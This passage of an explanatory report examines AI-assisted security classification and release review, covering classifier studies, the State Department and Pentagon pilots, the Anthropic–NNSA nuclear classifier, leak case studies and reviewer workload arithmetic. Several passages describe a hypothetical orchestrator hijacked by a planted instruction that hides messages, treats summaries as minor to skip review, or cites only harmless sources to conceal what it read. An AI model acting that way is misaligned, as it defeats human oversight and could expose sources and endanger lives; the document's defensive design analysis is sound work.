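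The model missed almost three in ten Top Secret documents, so it could not be the only check on a release. Gelbard and Hamilton had little training data, and the human labels they used as correct answers were sometimes doubtful. They suggest giving future models access to classification guides.

Results published in June 2026 were much better. In *SACHN-DeBERTa-v3-Large*, Sariçiçek and Dener (2026) adapted a larger DeBERTa model and reached 92% accuracy on 24,706 historical US diplomatic documents and 96% on 9,005 leaked cables. They removed markings such as "SECRET" from the text so that the model couldn't learn to read the marking and ignore the content. They also trained three general-purpose language models, none of which exceeded 65%. Those models had only 7 billion to 14 billion weights and were already old, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026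 would perform.

Neither study tested whether a model can tell a secret report from its own tearline, which covers the same subject in many of the same words but needs a lower classification. A model that has learned that militia attacks are usually Top Secret would give a properly sanitised summary the same level as the intercept. It would also repeat the mistakes of the officials who marked its training documents, including any habit of overclassifying.

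The US State Department has used AI on real decisions, though on the different question of whether old records still need protection. US agencies must review historically important classified records for this after 25 years. In an article for the American Historical Association (2023), Jeffery Charlston, who heads the department's review division, described a system for sorting diplomatic cables. Data scientists trained it on human decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996 and tested it on cables from 1997. Its decisions to declassify were right 99.29% of the time, but its decisions to keep cables classified were right only 81.43% of the time, because the department had deliberately made it favour keeping cables classified.

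The team then had people review a sample of cables from 1998, retrained the system on their decisions and ran it on the whole year:

| System's decision | Cables |
|---|---|
| No need for the department to keep it classified | 72,891 |
| Keep classified | 1,427 |
| Undecided | 47,218 |
| Total | 121,536 |

The computing took 20 minutes and did work that would have taken the reviewers a year. If the error rate from 1997 also applied to 1998, about 520 of the cables in the first row still needed protection. People therefore checked the results and handled the undecided cables themselves. According to the US Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024), the system had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024 and cut the number that people had to review by 80%. Federal News Network reported that it cost about $400,000 to develop and train.

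The evacuation's orchestrator would have a harder job than the State Department's system, which handled cables in a consistent format and had years of human decisions about them to learn from. A mistake about a cable from 1998 is also less likely to endanger someone than a mistake about last week's intercept. The most useful feature to copy is the third category, for undecided documents, which held 39% of the cables. Leaving some drafts undecided is safer than making the system choose a level for every one. Even so, a suggested level can mislead the person checking it, as *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) found with trained human classifiers.

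### The Pentagon's ACME pilot

On 5 October 2026, Steve Feinberg, the US deputy defence secretary, ordered a pilot of AI for current classification decisions. Lawrence reported that the Pentagon will start with a small deployment of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools from the Air Force, within six months. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions.

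That wording leaves open whether the system would record officials' decisions, serving as a better classification guide, or make those decisions itself, which the rules reserve for designated people. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models it would use.

In his memo, Feinberg blames outdated procedures for wrong classifications that keep useful data in separate systems, slow innovation and delay public releases. An Air Force notice from August describes hundreds of officials making original classification decisions with old software, which leads to frequent errors and too much classification. It also mentions a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Charlston said that the State Department's reviewers could handle at most eight million pages a year. At that rate, the Pentagon's backlog would take more than 17 years to review.

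It is unclear how much of ACME already exists. Feinberg's memo says the Air Force has created it, but IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* shows that on 28 August the service was still asking companies for ideas, with one week to reply. The notice links ACME to Battering Ram, a tool that Beauchamp described in 2025 as still under construction. Battering Ram turns paper classification guides into structured data, so that software can look up the conditions under which a fact is unclassified, Secret or Top Secret. By 24 November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the rollout had started.

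Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, sees good reasons for the pilot. Automation could correct labels that are too low, which expose plans to an enemy, as well as labels that are too high, which can keep information from allies who need it. Wallin also thinks the vast majority of the information is not sensitive enough for a wrong label to be a serious worry.

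Wallin is concerned about speed and scale. AI could misclassify information faster than people do, and nobody might notice before the department shared it. Allies would receive more information sooner, and an enemy might steal it from them if their security is weaker. An enemy could also piece together a secret from many declassified fragments. Wallin also questioned the pilot's apparently short duration.

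Wallin's point about most information is probably right, but it does not help much with the intercept, which is one of the few cases where a mistake could kill people or lose a source. ACME could still help the evacuation by giving the analysts a clear and current guide. But a central reference is also dangerous, because one wrong entry would affect every document that relies on it, and a complete list of what the government considers secret would be a valuable target for spies.

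### A public tool built on classified knowledge

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, have shown how classified expertise can improve an unclassified AI system. *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (Axios, August 2025) reported that they had built a classifier to detect conversations about making nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not know which questions would worry a weapons expert, and the experts could not simply tell it.

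As Anthropic describes it, the two sides worked in several steps:

1. NNSA staff spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment.
2. They wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that allowed them to share it with the company.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Using examples from the NNSA, it also generated hundreds of artificial conversations for testing, so it did not have to show the government what its users had written.
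4. Anthropic ran the classifier on the test conversations and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then improved the classifier and repeated the cycle.

The government therefore gave the company the list, the examples and the NNSA's feedback, but not the classified knowledge behind them. The list works like a tearline, giving the company what it needs to act on without the reasons. The feedback also needed care, because each verdict on a test conversation releases a little information, and hundreds of verdicts together could reveal where the experts draw the line.

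In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying conversations, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all conversations correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the test conversations were worrying, far more than in real use, where conversations about nuclear topics of any kind are rare. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 test conversations. With 300, only about 80 would have been harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags up to about 4% of harmless conversations could plausibly make no errors on 80.

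When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real conversations, it wrongly flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

The evacuation's analysts have less than a week to decide what to share. The NNSA had a year, and the signs of a worrying conversation probably change slowly. But the analysts could prepare the same way before the next crisis, by having experts write down what a planner may be told about any threat to a port.

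### Free summaries, approved sentences and fixed forms

Officials can approve in advance either sentences with a few blanks, such as "Clear [port] by [date], local time", or a form with a short list of permitted values in each field. The orchestrator would choose a sentence or fill in the form instead of writing its own text.

US intelligence agencies already use standard terms for some warnings. For certain unevaluated threats within the United States, ODNI tells them to describe a source as "potentially credible" if they have grounds to believe it, and its credibility as "undetermined" if they know too little to judge. In national terrorism alerts, an Elevated Alert warns of a credible threat whose timing and target are known only in general terms, and an Imminent Alert warns of a credible, specific and impending one. These terms let the government tell people how seriously to take a warning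 without explaining how it knows about the threat.

| | Free summary | Approved sentences | Fixed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Can explain an unexpected danger | Gives clear instructions in foreseen situations | Quick to read, and software can act on it |
| Risk of revealing the source | Highest, since any word may be a clue | Lower, since only the choice of sentence and the blanks vary | Lowest if it has few fields and broad values |
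| Risk of a wrong meaning | A small change in wording may go unnoticed | The closest sentence may not quite fit | A wrong value looks as normal as a right one |
| Work for the reviewer | Read the whole text and check its meaning | Check the choice and the blanks | Check each value |

Forms and approved sentences also leave a compromised orchestrator less room to hide a message, but they do not prevent aggregation. The militia could still compare ten forms with different dates and see that each change follows one of the commander's calls.

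A form also needs a way to express doubt. If its only options for reliability are "high" and "low", the orchestrator has to label a credible report with an uncertain date as one or the other. The evacuation form should include an "undetermined" option, the deadline's time zone and the warning's expiry time. ODNI similarly requires tearlines for national terrorism alerts to state how long their content applies, if the agency knows.

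A form would work well for the intercept. It would give the port, a deadline of the end of the 13th local time, a safe distance of 10 kilometres, a rating of "potentially credible" and a note that the date may change. If the analysts then learned that the militia had mined the main channel, the form might have no field for it. They would have to write a free-text summary, and the reviewer would need enough time to compare it with the original report and the release history.

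## How reliable is the person who approves a release?

A person at the release gate decides whether the orchestrator's draft can leave the Top Secret network. That person can't be relied on to catch every problem that guards and AI filters miss, because people miss what a screen does not show them and tend to check less carefully when nearly everything they check is fine.

### The approval procedure

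Australia's current rules, in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Data transfers* (2026), require a "trustworthy source" to review, authorise and digitally sign anything that leaves a Secret or Top Secret system. The chief information security officer decides who qualifies and may choose services as well as people, so software could approve some releases. In New Zealand, the people designated to approve exports may include an agency's security managers, according to GCSB.

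A security manager knows the rules but may know little about the militia. The older US procedure in *Trusted Download*, from the Defense Security Service (DSS), puts more weight on knowledge of the subject. DSS, which oversaw security at defence contractors, required a "Knowledgeable User", an expert on the material who knew all the relevant classification guides and had been trained in the risks of moving data to a lower classification level. DSS's successor, DCSA, kept a similar test. On its *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* (2020), a manager requests the authorisation, the employee accepts responsibility, and a security officer certifies that the employee knows the guides.

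In the evacuation, a release could work like this:

1. The orchestrator submits a draft with a proposed classification. Software outside the model attaches a list of every report the orchestrator read.
2. The guard converts the draft to plain text and shows that version to the reviewer.
3. The reviewer, an analyst from the agency that intercepted the call, compares the draft with the report, the classification guide and the release history.
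4. The reviewer approves or rejects the draft. If the reviewer edits it, the new text goes back to step 2.
5. The reviewer signs the approved text digitally. The guard checks the signature and blocks the message if even one character has changed since.
6. The system logs the release. Under the Australian rules, the log should ideally show who authorised the transfer, what moved, from where to where, when, why and how.

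The signature proves who approved the text, but not that they read it. Australian organisations must check the full logs of their Secret and Top Secret systems at least once a month, so a check could come after a two-week evacuation has ended. Logging rejected drafts and the time spent on each review would help a supervisor spot someone who approves every draft within ten seconds.

The Australian and New Zealand rules require an authorised approver, but not a second one. Some guards let administrators require either one reviewer or two, including ISSE, which is described by CSIAC, a US defence information centre. A second reviewer makes most sense for free text based on a compartmented source, especially if the two people check different things. In the evacuation, the analyst could look for clues to the source, while an officer who knows the planners' work checks that they won't misread the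 deadline.

### What "reliable human review" means

Cross-domain guidance calls this manual step *reliable human review*. The Air Force Research Laboratory (2021) lists it among the functions of X-ARBITOR, the guard that succeeded ISSE. The Australian Signals Directorate wants any manual step to be a secure process that reveals hidden content to a reviewer who knows the material. "Reliable" therefore describes what the process should achieve, not people's natural ability to do the job.

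The Directorate warns that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they can get worse as messages become longer or more frequent. It gives no figures for either effect.

The DSS procedure shows how much work it takes to find hidden content by hand. For a PowerPoint file, the reviewer had to check the headers, notes and master slides, then separate the objects on every slide and move them around in case something lay underneath. For a Word file, the reviewer had to check the tracked changes, comments, footnotes and file properties, and look behind the pictures. The only method DSS considered "SAFE" was to print the document, which leaves any hidden layer behind, have a knowledgeable person read the printout, and scan the pages into the lower system.

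### The Calipari report

On 4 March 2005, US soldiers at a checkpoint in Baghdad shot dead Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer. The US-led command in Iraq later published its investigation as a PDF, with black boxes over the classified parts. The boxes covered the text on the screen but left it in the file. Anyone could read a blacked-out section by copying it into Notepad, according to Route Fifty's *Acrobat user gaffe exposes classified Defense information* (2005). An Italian blogger noticed this shortly after the report appeared.

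Stars and Stripes' *Bloggers recover classified info from US report* (2005) reported that the text under the boxes described the number and type of insurgent attacks on the road to Baghdad airport and how soldiers ran their checkpoints. Officials called the full release an accident and could not say how it had happened. The command's spokesman admitted that its procedures were "inadequate".

Anyone who checked the report on a screen would have seen the secret text covered, but it was still in the file underneath. Printing the report and scanning it back in would have removed that text.

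Converting the PDF to plain text before the review would have shown the reviewer the hidden text, which they could then have deleted. Converting it after the review would have made things worse, because the hidden text would have gone out as ordinary visible text. DSS told reviewers to convert most files before reading them. The evacuation's reviewer should therefore see the guard's converted copy instead of the orchestrator's original file.

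### The Afghan spreadsheet

In February 2022, an official at the British Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet to someone outside government. It seemed to list about 150 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, but it also contained hidden personal information about more than 18,500 other applications. According to AfghanEvac, a group that supports Afghan resettlement, the sender apparently did not know that spreadsheets could hide data this way.

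The ministry discovered the leak only in August 2023, after part of the data appeared on Facebook, and a court order kept the leak from the public until July 2025. Meanwhile, the government set up a secret resettlement route for the people affected. Markson (2026), in *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find*, reports that an estimated 7,355 people were offered resettlement.

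The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, accepted that the official had shared the document intentionally and after some thought (ICO, 2025). But the official had made a decision only about the 150 visible applicants, not the others.

The leak happened even though ministry staff had already been warned about sharing files with hidden tabs, according to BBC News' *MoD staff warned not to share hidden data before Afghan leak*. A parliamentary committee's press release on Wired-Gov says the unit also had 49 breaches and was using Excel spreadsheets instead of a proper casework system. The file held more than 120 times as many records as it appeared to, so a program that counted the rows could easily have caught the problem.

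Converting the orchestrator's drafts to plain text would remove hidden tabs and layers, but not clues in the wording. A program could help the reviewer spot those clues by highlighting phrases that also appear in the original report, such as "before the fishermen are up".

### How carefully people check a computer's work

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, they rated only about 20% correctly. The most experienced group fell from 82% to about 46%, so experience reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

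The average effect may be smaller. In *Automation Bias* (2012), Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of computer advice, mostly in healthcare, and found that people were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision when given wrong advice than when given none. Stites and colleagues studied a task closer to the reviewer's and found that suggested classifications can mislead trained classifiers. As a precaution, the reviewer could choose a classification before seeing the one the orchestrator proposed.

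Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, normally asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this rate does not prove that users were careless. Similarly, if 1% of the orchestrator's drafts contained a spill, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. The share of harmful requests that users approved would be a better test, but the 93% figure covers all requests.

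Anthropic also found in February 2026 that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. The experienced users interrupted it more often, so some of them had probably switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That can work for programming, where a user can often undo a mistake, but it would not work at a release gate, because a disclosure can't be undone once the planners have read the summary.

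Rare problems are especially easy to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a summary is different from searching a picture, but the reviewer has the same difficulty, since a good orchestrator would produce few drafts that contain a problem.

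### Reviewers disagree about what is secret

Measuring a reviewer's accuracy requires knowing the right answer, which is often disputed. In 2010, US defence officials had 433 passages removed from *Operation Dark Heart*, a memoir of the war in Afghanistan. In January 2013 the government concluded that the information in 198 of them (46%) was no longer classified, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a group that tracks government secrecy. A writer for the federation had earlier thought that perhaps 10% of the removed passages were sensitive at all.

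The censors were also inconsistent. They blacked out the name of the actor Ned Beatty on page 15 but left it in the index.

The 46% figure comes from a single book, so it is not a general error rate, and officials may have declassified some of the information after 2010. When the State Department ran a larger test of its system for sorting old cables, it counted the human decisions as correct, so the published error rates measure how often the software disagreed with people, not how often the people were wrong.

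### The April 2026 guidance on AI agents

On 30 April 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain released joint guidance on AI agents (NSA, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. If the Top Secret orchestrator could skip review for summaries it judged minor, a planted instruction could cause it to treat every summary as minor.

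The agencies want people to approve actions in advance where a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to reverse. Their examples include sending data out of a network, which clearly covers sending a summary to the planners. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it, and regularly testing whether the agent can get around human approval.

The guidance notes that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that their logs can be so long and repetitive that useful information is hard to find. However, it does not suggest how many approvals one person can handle or give figures on how often reviewers make mistakes.

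It also contains a much stricter recommendation, to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this rules out an orchestrator that handles intercepted calls, however good its reviewers are. A government that builds one anyway accepts a risk that its own cyber security agency may have advised against.

### How many reviewers, and how many mistakes?

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the Top Secret orchestrator writes 2,000 drafts a day and each takes five minutes to review. That is about 167 hours of review a day, so the government would need 21 reviewers working eight hours each without a break, and each would read about 95 drafts.

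If 1% of the drafts contain a spill, there are 20 spills a day. Reviewers who catch 90% of them let two through. Now add an AI filter that catches 80% of spills before the reviewers see them. It leaves four, and if the reviewers still catch 90%, an average of 0.4 a day get through:

2,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.9) = 0.4.

This calculation assumes that the filter and the reviewers make mistakes independently, but the filter may catch the obvious spills, such as a commander's name, and miss the subtle ones that people also miss. If the reviewers would have caught all 16 spills that the filter catches, the filter prevents nothing and two spills still get through.

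| Arrangement | Spills released per day |
|---|---|
| No checks | 20 |
| Filter only | 4 |
| Reviewers only | 2 |
| Filter and reviewers, with independent errors | 0.4 |
| Filter and reviewers, if the filter catches only spills the reviewers would catch | 2 |

The filter could also make the reviewers less accurate. With only four spills left among nearly 2,000 drafts, each reviewer would see one about every five working days. If rare spills are as easy to miss as rare tools in a picture, the reviewers' 90% detection rate would fall. They might also relax because they know the filter has already checked every draft.

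If the reviewers also wrongly reject 5% of the harmless drafts, they hold back 99 useful messages a day.

### Ways to improve the review

The most effective change is to give reviewers fewer drafts. Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 are routine fixed forms, such as requests for a ship's position, and software can release them automatically. Five reviewers, a quarter of the original staff, could then spend 20 minutes on each of the remaining 100 drafts, four times as long as before. Australia's rules appear to allow automatic release if the chief information security officer authorises the software. New Zealand's would still require a person's approval.

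Automatic release is suitable only if nothing in the form depends on information too secret for the recipient. The form that gives the planners their deadline has the same simple fields as a routine one, but a person should approve it because its date comes from the intercept. Label-tracking software could distinguish the two kinds of form, but the orchestrator should not do this itself.

Showing the sources beside the summary helps reviewers compare the two without searching for the original. The April guidance recommends that agents show where the main parts of their answers came from, and that logs record what information they retrieved. The release gate needs both the citations and the log, because an orchestrator controlled by a planted instruction could cite only the shipping timetable and leave out the intercept. A log kept by separate software would show that it had read the intercept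 too. The reviewer also needs clearance for every source on the screen, which limits who can do the job.

Managers can measure how often reviewers catch spills by adding invented ones to the queue, as airports do when they project images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The guard has to recognise these test drafts and block them even if a reviewer approves them. Adding 20 a day would take 100 minutes of the team's time and produce 100 results in five days. If reviewers caught 90 of the 100, their true catch rate for such spills would probably be between 83% and 94%. Reviewers would also see spills more often, which may keep them alert. However, if the test spills were easier to spot than real ones, the measured catch rate would be too high.

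A rate limit can stop reviewers from rushing, but it can also create a backlog. If 2,000 drafts arrive each day and only five reviewers are available, each limited to 96 drafts a day, the backlog grows by 1,520 drafts a day, and the warning about the port could be among them. It is better to limit how many drafts the orchestrator may submit and to put warnings about threats to life at the front of the queue.

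Sampling saves the most time but prevents the fewest spills. DSS allowed reviewers of large printed documents to check as little as 20% of the output. If reviewers in the example checked a random 20% of the drafts, on average they would see four of the 20 spills and catch 3.6, so more than 16 would get through every day. Sampling works better as a later check on forms that software has already released, because it can show that a form has started to leak and staff can then stop using it.

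### Delay and spills both cost something

The Afghan leak gives some idea of what a spill can cost. The Ministry of Defence put its secret relocation plan at £850 million, excluding legal action and possible compensation, according to Black Country Radio's *MoD hasn't done enough to prevent further data breaches following Afghan leak*. That is about £45,000 for each of the nearly 19,000 applicants. The leak also frightened people who learned that the Taliban might have their names.

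Withholding information also does harm, though this is harder to measure. The ICO stressed that data protection should never stop officials from sharing information needed to prevent harm, and recognised that the official in the Afghan case had an urgent reason to share the file. Slow procedures are also common. Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, describes moving data between unclassified and classified US defence systems by burning CDs, and calls the process "cumbersome".

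Reviewers have a personal reason to refuse when they are unsure. After a spill, investigators can find out who approved the release, but few people learn about a useful message that never arrived. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants users to be accountable for every transfer they perform, but its transfer rules don't make them similarly accountable for messages they wrongly hold back. An agency could reduce this imbalance by requiring reviewers to record a reason for every refusal and by passing any urgent draft to a senior official if nobody decides within a set time. The draft should not go out automatically when the time runs out, because an attacker could then release a secret by flooding the queue.

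A simple rule can help decide whether another check is worth the wait. Let Δp be the amount by which the check reduces the chance of a spill, S the harm a spill would do and D the harm caused by the delay. The check is worthwhile if

Δp × S > D.

Nobody can put exact numbers on S and D in a crisis, but D clearly changes with time. On the morning of the 9th, with five days until the attack, a second reviewer could spend an hour on the planners' warning and the delay would do little harm. If the analysts learned on the evening of the 13th that a ship was still in port, an hour's delay could mean the passengers lost their chance to leave. The reviewer on duty that night should already have an approved sentence to send.
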